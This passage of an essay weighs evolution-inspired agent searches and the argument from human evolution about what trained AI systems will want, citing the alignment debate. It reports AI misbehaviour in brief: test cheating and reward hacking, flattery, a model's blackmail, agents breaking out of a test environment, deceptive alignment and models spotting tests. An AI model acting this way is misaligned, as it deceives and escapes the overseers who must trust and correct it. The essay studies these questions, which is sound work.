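The score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of how well the agent writes software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The improvement in the score is more trustworthy because every agent used the same language model,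 with the same memorised training data, although some changes to the agent may have made that data easier to use. The gain on Polyglot suggests that the improvement was not limited to one benchmark.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, chooses parent agents partly by how well their descendants perform, because Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk. Lo and Zhao describe two further examples from 2026: AIDE², an AI research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and tests the results, and work by Lee and colleagues on systems of several agents that improve themselves. These systems select among agents only in a limited sense, because the search usually changes the code around a model that gradient training has already made capable.

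### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger search. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, and the question is one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to the paper, a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

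All the agents ran on the same unreleased model. OpenAI divided them into groups and asked some to prove that flows always remain smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could send messages within their group. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had answered a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the start, and another model spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

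Lo and Zhao compare this search to evolution because the agents generated variants, kept promising ones and passed on useful information. The comparison fits the attempts at a proof, because they varied and were selected, and later attempts resembled the earlier ones that agents built on. It does not fit the agents themselves, because they shared one set of weights and a successful agent left no modified copies. OpenAI did move the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the project, but that version came from gradient training, not from competition between the agents.

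How much 10,000 agents help depends on the problem. Suppose a proof needs a single idea that an agent has once in 10,000 tries. With one try each, 10,000 agents have a 63% chance of finding it, even if they never communicate. Now suppose the proof needs ten ideas, and an agent has a one in ten chance of finding each. An agent working alone finds all ten once in 10 billion tries, so 10,000 separate agents would almost certainly fail. If the agents can recognise a correct idea and share it, around 1,000 of them find the first idea in the first round, everyone continues from there, and they finish in about ten rounds. Even 100 agents would be nearly as fast, since the chance that all of them miss a given idea in one round is only 0.003%. Most of the gain in this second case comes from sharing, which requires that agents can tell a good partial result from a bad one.

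OpenAI's account does not specify which situation Navier–Stokes resembled. It includes no comparison with one agent, a smaller group, or 10,000 agents that could not communicate. The agents' own contribution is also hard to measure because staff decided where to send agents and which findings to share.

Outsiders have partly checked the proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks that the code does accurately reflect a solution and that the problem is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to check that this statement is the real problem. Hindustan Times'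 *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* makes this point about a separate Navier–Stokes claim by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. The theorem looks likely to stand, but the paper needs more work. Checking the proof also cannot confirm OpenAI's description of how the agents found it.

### What the comparisons isolate

| System | What varied | What later versions inherited | What decided which ones continued | What gradients did | Best test of the population's contribution |
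|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Weights, rewards and settings | All three | Wins | Trained the weights | Population against self-play, with the same network and points |
| AlphaStar | Strategies and roles | Each agent kept its own weights | No copying between agents | Trained the weights | League with and without exploiters |
| Hide-and-seek | Behaviour of one shared network | The shared weights | No selection | Trained the weights | Shared against separate networks |
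| Tierra and Avida | Program code | Code | Success in copying | None | None |
| Hayek machine | Agents' code | Code | Wealth | None | None |
| Voices in DeepSeek-R1 | Passages of reasoning | The model's weights | No selection of voices | Trained the one model | None |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a task | Code | Test scores | None during the search | Search with and without inheritance |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code | Code | Benchmark scores | None during the search | Search with and without an archive |
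| Navier–Stokes | Attempts at a proof | Written findings | Judgements by agents and staff | Improved the shared model separately | None |

Capture the flag, Avida, the Hayek machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine support the claim that selection in a population is enough to produce complex abilities, though only within narrow tasks and with rewards that people designed. AlphaStar and hide-and-seek did not rely on copying the better agents, so they instead support the claim that opponents are a good source of problems. The Navier–Stokes experiment was a parallel search with shared results. None of the experiments produced a general mind from agents that lacked one.

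The evidence that a population is necessary is much weaker. Hide-and-seek is evidence against it, because a single network went through all six stages. The ablations of AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine show that a search does better when it can return to earlier successes, but a single agent with good notes could do that too. To show that a population was necessary, researchers would have to give a single agent the same resources and see it fail. For Navier–Stokes, they would have to let one agent write about 130 billion tokens, OpenAI's figure for the whole effort on that problem, and consult a record of its own findings. One agent would take far longer than 88 hours to do this, so a population might be necessary for speed even if one agent could eventually find the same proof.

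## What human evolution says about the goals of trained systems

Evolution is also the basis for a common argument about what artificial minds would want. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves.
2. It produced humans, who mostly want other things. They use contraception, for example, and very few try to have as many children as they can.
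3. Developers make AI by a similar process, which favours whatever scores well in training.
4. So a trained AI will not want what its developers trained it for.

In its weak form, the argument is that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it, and one example is enough to prove this. In its strong form, it is a prediction about AI. That prediction depends on how often such mismatches arise in gradient training, and a single example from a different process is little evidence of how often they do.

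### From illustration to prediction

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses evolution mainly as an illustration. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. The network it produces might be another, if it has learned to compare plans. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Engineers choose the loss, but not the objective that a mesa-optimiser ends up with.

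Suppose engineers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red boxes, the first would go to a door and the second would go just as skilfully to a box. A team led by Lauro Langosco found a real case in a video game. During training, a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far end.

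Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the outer optimiser and human brains as mesa-optimisers. A plant only follows inherited rules, but people can make plans that no ancestor made, such as building a computer or deciding to have no children. They did not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny, and called it an "evocative analogy" and only to some extent an existence proof.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, used the comparison with human evolution in forecasting a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that had made it behave well stop working. A passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* points out that people could now reason explicitly about spreading their genes, but invent condoms instead.

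Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its strongest form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use evolution as a cautionary tale in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). To get from a mismatch to that conclusion, they also need two claims that the human example does not support: that few of the goals a system could learn would be good for people, and that training does not favour those few.

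### Whether human learning is the better comparison

Quintin Pope argues that evolution shaped people's reward circuits and learning rules, and that each person's desires then develop over a lifetime. He therefore considers human learning a much better guide to AI training than human evolution is. He treats people in the ancestral and modern environments as separate training runs.

Yudkowsky often uses the example of ice cream, which people love although their ancestors never encountered it. Pope replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that selection could not act against a taste for something that did not exist, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it. Developers do have this advantage, but only for behaviour they can produce in training and recognise as bad.

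In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is not reassured by the idea of separate training runs. He points out that if each person is a fresh run, what people want depends heavily on the details of their training, and developers keep changing the details of training as they build more capable systems. He is right that this makes the outcome uncertain, but uncertainty does not support a confident prediction of failure. Developers also choose their training data, which nobody did for our ancestors.

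Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, go further than Pope. Selection can influence behaviour only through a small genome, while gradient descent and human learning both adjust the network that produces the behaviour. They therefore expect results to match training closely, and write that "you do get what you train for". In support, they argue that someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too.

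The example supports their view less than it seems to. Medieval Europe had such a culture, yet some of its merchants still charged interest by hiding it in currency exchanges. Upbringing may predict people's beliefs better than their behaviour when money is at stake.

A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also disputes how much control developers have. The commenter argues that developers affect the weights only through a loss function and an update rule, both simple enough to fit in DNA, and often choose the loss by trial and error. This is right about the rule but leaves out the data. A genome could hold the formula for the pretraining loss but not trillions of words of text, and much of the developers' influence comes from the examples and tasks they choose. That influence is still limited to what they know how to put into an example or a test.

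### Two uses of the small genome

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they think the difference makes AIs less likely to be truly friendly. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when betrayal is safe, so the simplest way for evolution to make people look like good friends was to give them real feelings of friendship. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns in a network, so the network could learn to produce friendly conversation without those feelings, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

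This mechanism is plausible, but it is a conjecture about both brains and networks, and it weakens the argument from evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution would almost certainly give different results if rerun from the jellyfish stage, and that gradient descent would give different results even in our ancestors' environment. If the outcome depends so much on the process, human desires are poor evidence of what gradient descent will produce. If they reply that this unpredictability is itself the danger, their argument depends on most of the possible outcomes being bad, which one species' history cannot establish.

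In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist called Doomimir, Doomimir grants that evolution and gradient training differ but denies that the differences matter to the lesson he draws. Evolution, he says, is our only example of an outer search producing a general intelligence. The differences don't affect that existence proof, but they matter a great deal to a forecast, because a forecaster has to know which features of evolution caused the mismatch between what it selected for and what humans want.

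### Whether evolution could have succeeded

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that there may be no genome that could reliably make people want to spread their genes in every environment, because that goal is highly abstract and our ancestors had no concept of a gene. But some possible brain might have that goal, and training shapes something more like a brain than a genome. Evolution's failure would then be a warning to developers who chose only an architecture and a few settings and left everything else to chance.

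*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that a language model does have the relevant concepts. It can define genetic fitness, or describe what its developers want from it, before they try to give it that goal.

But a model can understand a goal without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to something else. Such a model could score perfectly until it no longer had a reason to. The essay on breeding accepts that understanding is not enough, but argues that later training does connect concepts to behaviour. For example, models can learn to notice that a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to question it gently. Such examples are good evidence of how models will behave in situations like those in training, but much weaker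 evidence of how they will behave in unfamiliar ones.

### Human numbers

Jacob Cannell rejects the premise that humans turned out badly by evolution's measure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and counts only extinction or near-extinction as failure. There are about 8 billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species.

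Critics correctly object that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to* their rivals, whatever the total. But relative frequency cannot show whether humanity as a whole has succeeded, since the shares within a species always add up to 1. We can still ask whether individuals try to spread their own genes, and mostly they don't. *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to the book, notes that sperm banks pay their donors instead of charging them, and that most tyrants did not try to have thousands of children.

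*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* tests the same point with an imagined offer to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who wanted only genetic fitness would be delighted to accept. Cannell could agree that nobody would, because he is measuring results rather than desires.

Whether people will keep spreading their genes is harder to settle. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to make fewer copies of their genes as technology improves, and birth rates are already falling. In *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, Cannell replies that human fitness has grown enormously since farming began about 10,000 years ago, as our power over our surroundings increased. But much of that growth came from preventing early deaths. Once nearly every child survives, saving more children adds little, and contraception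 still reduces births. Past growth also doesn't rule out the possibility that people will one day choose to live as computer programs with no genes.

Selection still acts on humans. If a desire for children is partly heritable, it should become more common among people who can choose how many to have. That correction takes many generations, and people might not have that much time if a powerful AI pursued the wrong goal.

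Cannell's argument shows that a mismatch in desires need not lead to disaster, but the observation selection effect described earlier makes our survival weaker evidence than it seems.

The outcome also depends on how many independent agents hold power. In the discussion of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a participant imagines one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. That leaves a 10% to 50% risk that it would not, which is far too high. The participant expects that many AI agents will share power instead, and that their individual quirks will average out.

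Suppose each agent's goals have a part of size 0.1 that favours humanity and a part of size 1 that points in a random direction at right angles to the first. In the average of 10,000 independent agents, the random part shrinks to about 0.01, and the cosine between the average goal and humanity's interests is about 0.995. But if all 10,000 are copies of one model, they share the same random part, so it doesn't cancel and the cosine stays at about 0.1. Many agents would therefore be much safer than one only if their mistakes differed and power followed the average of their goals.

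### The sudden gain in human ability

Soares's sharp left turn argument also depends on abilities growing quickly. Humans gained enormous power over nature in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and he expects AI systems to make a similar jump.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope argues that culture caused the jump in human capabilities, for a reason that does not apply to AI. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.26 billion in total, while selection makes one. In most animals, death erases nearly everything learned. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000, each generation passes on the equivalent of about 126,000 updates, so knowledge grows roughly 100,000 times faster than selection alone would allow. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, because they keep the trained weights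 and already use most of their computing power to train large models rather than to search for better learning rules.

Pope says that for AI to repeat the human jump, developers would have to create a learner inside their system, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that shaped it, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz answers that the inner learner would only have to be better than the process that shaped it at the things that matter, whether or not anyone created it deliberately.

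Mowshowitz also thinks Pope has described another route to the same result. Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up greatly if AI does AI research or seeks out useful training data. Mowshowitz thinks this closely resembles people improving how they teach their children, which is how Pope explains the jump in human abilities. Pope expects a smaller jump for AI, with time to experiment along the way. Mowshowitz replies that a few years of rapid change would be sharp enough, coming after an industrial age that lasted centuries and an information age that lasted decades.

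Writers disagree about whether human evolution is evidence about the goals of trained systems. Mowshowitz argues that it is. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, he reasons, we would surely be less worried about AI, so what actually happened should make us more worried.

Pope replies that the sudden human jump is not evidence for or against the idea that some general feature of optimisation causes such jumps. He thinks the human jump was almost certain with or without such a feature, because culture was enough to cause it.

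Pope's reasoning is valid but requires great confidence in the cultural explanation. If culture alone had an 80% chance of producing the jump, and a general feature would have made it certain, then observing the jump multiplies the odds in favour of a general feature by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If culture alone had a 50% chance, the odds double. So the jump can be evidence for a general feature, as Mowshowitz argues, but weak evidence, as Pope argues.

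Even if a jump in ability were certain, it would not show that safety methods would fail. Pope lists eight methods for improving a model's behaviour and eleven technical advances, and expects none of the methods to conflict disastrously with any of the advances. Mowshowitz answers that the examples come from systems of similar ability, so they do not test what happens when ability rises sharply. Barnett and colleagues offer a somewhat better test. They say that OpenAI's models became much more controllable as their abilities grew between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, as described earlier. Greater ability evidently does not rule out control, but it can create new ways for control to fail.

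### The argument under each mapping

Under *weights as genome*, a trained network in an unfamiliar conversation corresponds to a modern human with ancient genes. This comparison is the most defensible basis for the claim that developers use a process similar to evolution, because the mathematical matches with selection apply to training steps. But a person's desires develop through a lifetime of learning, whereas a network starts each session with most of its behaviour already in its weights and usually learns only from the text in front of it. The human mismatch therefore came partly from a stage of learning that the network largely lacks. The comparison is stronger for agents that keep learning while they work.

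If we treat *weights as brain*, training corresponds to a person's experience of reward rather than to the survival of genes, which changes the premise about what the process favoured. People come to want many things that have rewarded them, such as food, music and friends. But most do not want reward itself above all else, and would refuse a life spent on a drug that gave constant pleasure. So a trained system need not want reward either. Its goals do look easier to predict under this comparison, since they would probably resemble things that accompanied reward in training.

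Comparing training to the way a brain learns from reward also has a weakness, because nobody can choose what a brain finds rewarding. The essay on breeding notes that brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating, and it suggests combining this comparison with dog breeding, since breeders and developers both decide what to favour. But even gentle dogs, if they became superintelligent, might prefer ideal owners to us and could replace humanity with something more devoted to them.

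That example belongs partly to *models as organisms*, in which developers copy some systems and drop others. A successful system need not want to be copied, any more than a wheat plant does, so the existence proof still holds. But the practical danger differs from the one in the human example, which is a gap between what selection favours and what humans want. When a market favours flattering systems, the harm comes from the flattery that selection directly favours.

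### Evidence from trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the dispute to estimating a war's casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million, which is useful to know when predicting the next one. But it would be absurd to use that statistic for a particular war once battlefield reports had come in. Likewise, even poor evidence about how trained models behave should outweigh a comparison with evolution.

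A commenter on the essay replies that evolution was only one example of a more general argument. Nobody can tell from a low loss alone how a network achieves it, so nobody can infer from the loss how the network will behave in new situations. This argument is better than the analogy, and it justifies testing models instead of assuming that their goals are good or bad.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a controlled example with Gemma 3, a language model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused the same questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

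The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B. The model retained the answers, but the training had made it express the policy that withheld them. In another experiment, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on that year's tasks but left it performing poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027.

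Barzdukas and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training changes only the share *w*ᵢ of answers that come from each policy. If *w*ᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), reinforcement learning changes ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄),

where *r*ᵢ is the policy's average reward and R̄ the average over all of them. Policies with lower rewards eventually disappear, as they would under the replicator equation. But when two policies earn the same top reward, natural selection would preserve the ratio between them, whereas here the extra *w*ᵢ lets the more common one pull further ahead. If seeking doors and seeking red things were two such policies, the model's earlier training would determine which one prevailed.

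The researchers built in both the policies and the refusals, so the experiment does not show how often such failures arise naturally. Like the human example, it proves only that they are possible. But because the experiment used a language model trained by reinforcement learning, this conclusion does not depend on how similar evolution is to training.

Evidence from commercial models is more realistic but harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the test and fails the rest. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 62.5% if the testers discard those attempts. The counting method makes a significant difference to the score only when a model cheats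 fairly often.

Cheating shows that a model does not reliably do what its developers intend, but it does not show which part of training failed. If earlier tests rewarded successful cheating, the model learned what the reward favoured, and the reward was wrong. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of outer alignment. The argument from evolution is about failures of inner alignment, where the reward is right but the system learns some other objective. A test score cannot distinguish these failures, but examining what training rewarded might.

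The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, which Barnett and colleagues list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, and ChatGPT became very flattering after an update. Both may have learned to do what their training rewarded. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4's blackmail less well, unless something in its training had rewarded similar behaviour.

Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail and flattery by AI models are human vices, not signs of alien desires. They add that such behaviour is rare, although millions of people use the models daily. This counts against the claim that models have alien goals, but it is only partly reassuring because, as a commenter on their essay points out, a person with ordinary selfish desires and overwhelming power could be disastrous.

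Some results fit neither evolution nor human learning well. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The essay on breeding notes that people don't usually change their whole character after a few recent rewards. Researchers have since reduced the effect with "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions openly ask for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. They found this remedy by experimenting on models. Such experiments can also measure how often a mismatch occurs, in which situations, and after what kind of training, which a comparison with human evolution can't.

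But testers have to observe the behaviour they want to measure. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. If newer models behave better in tests, their goals may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising tests.
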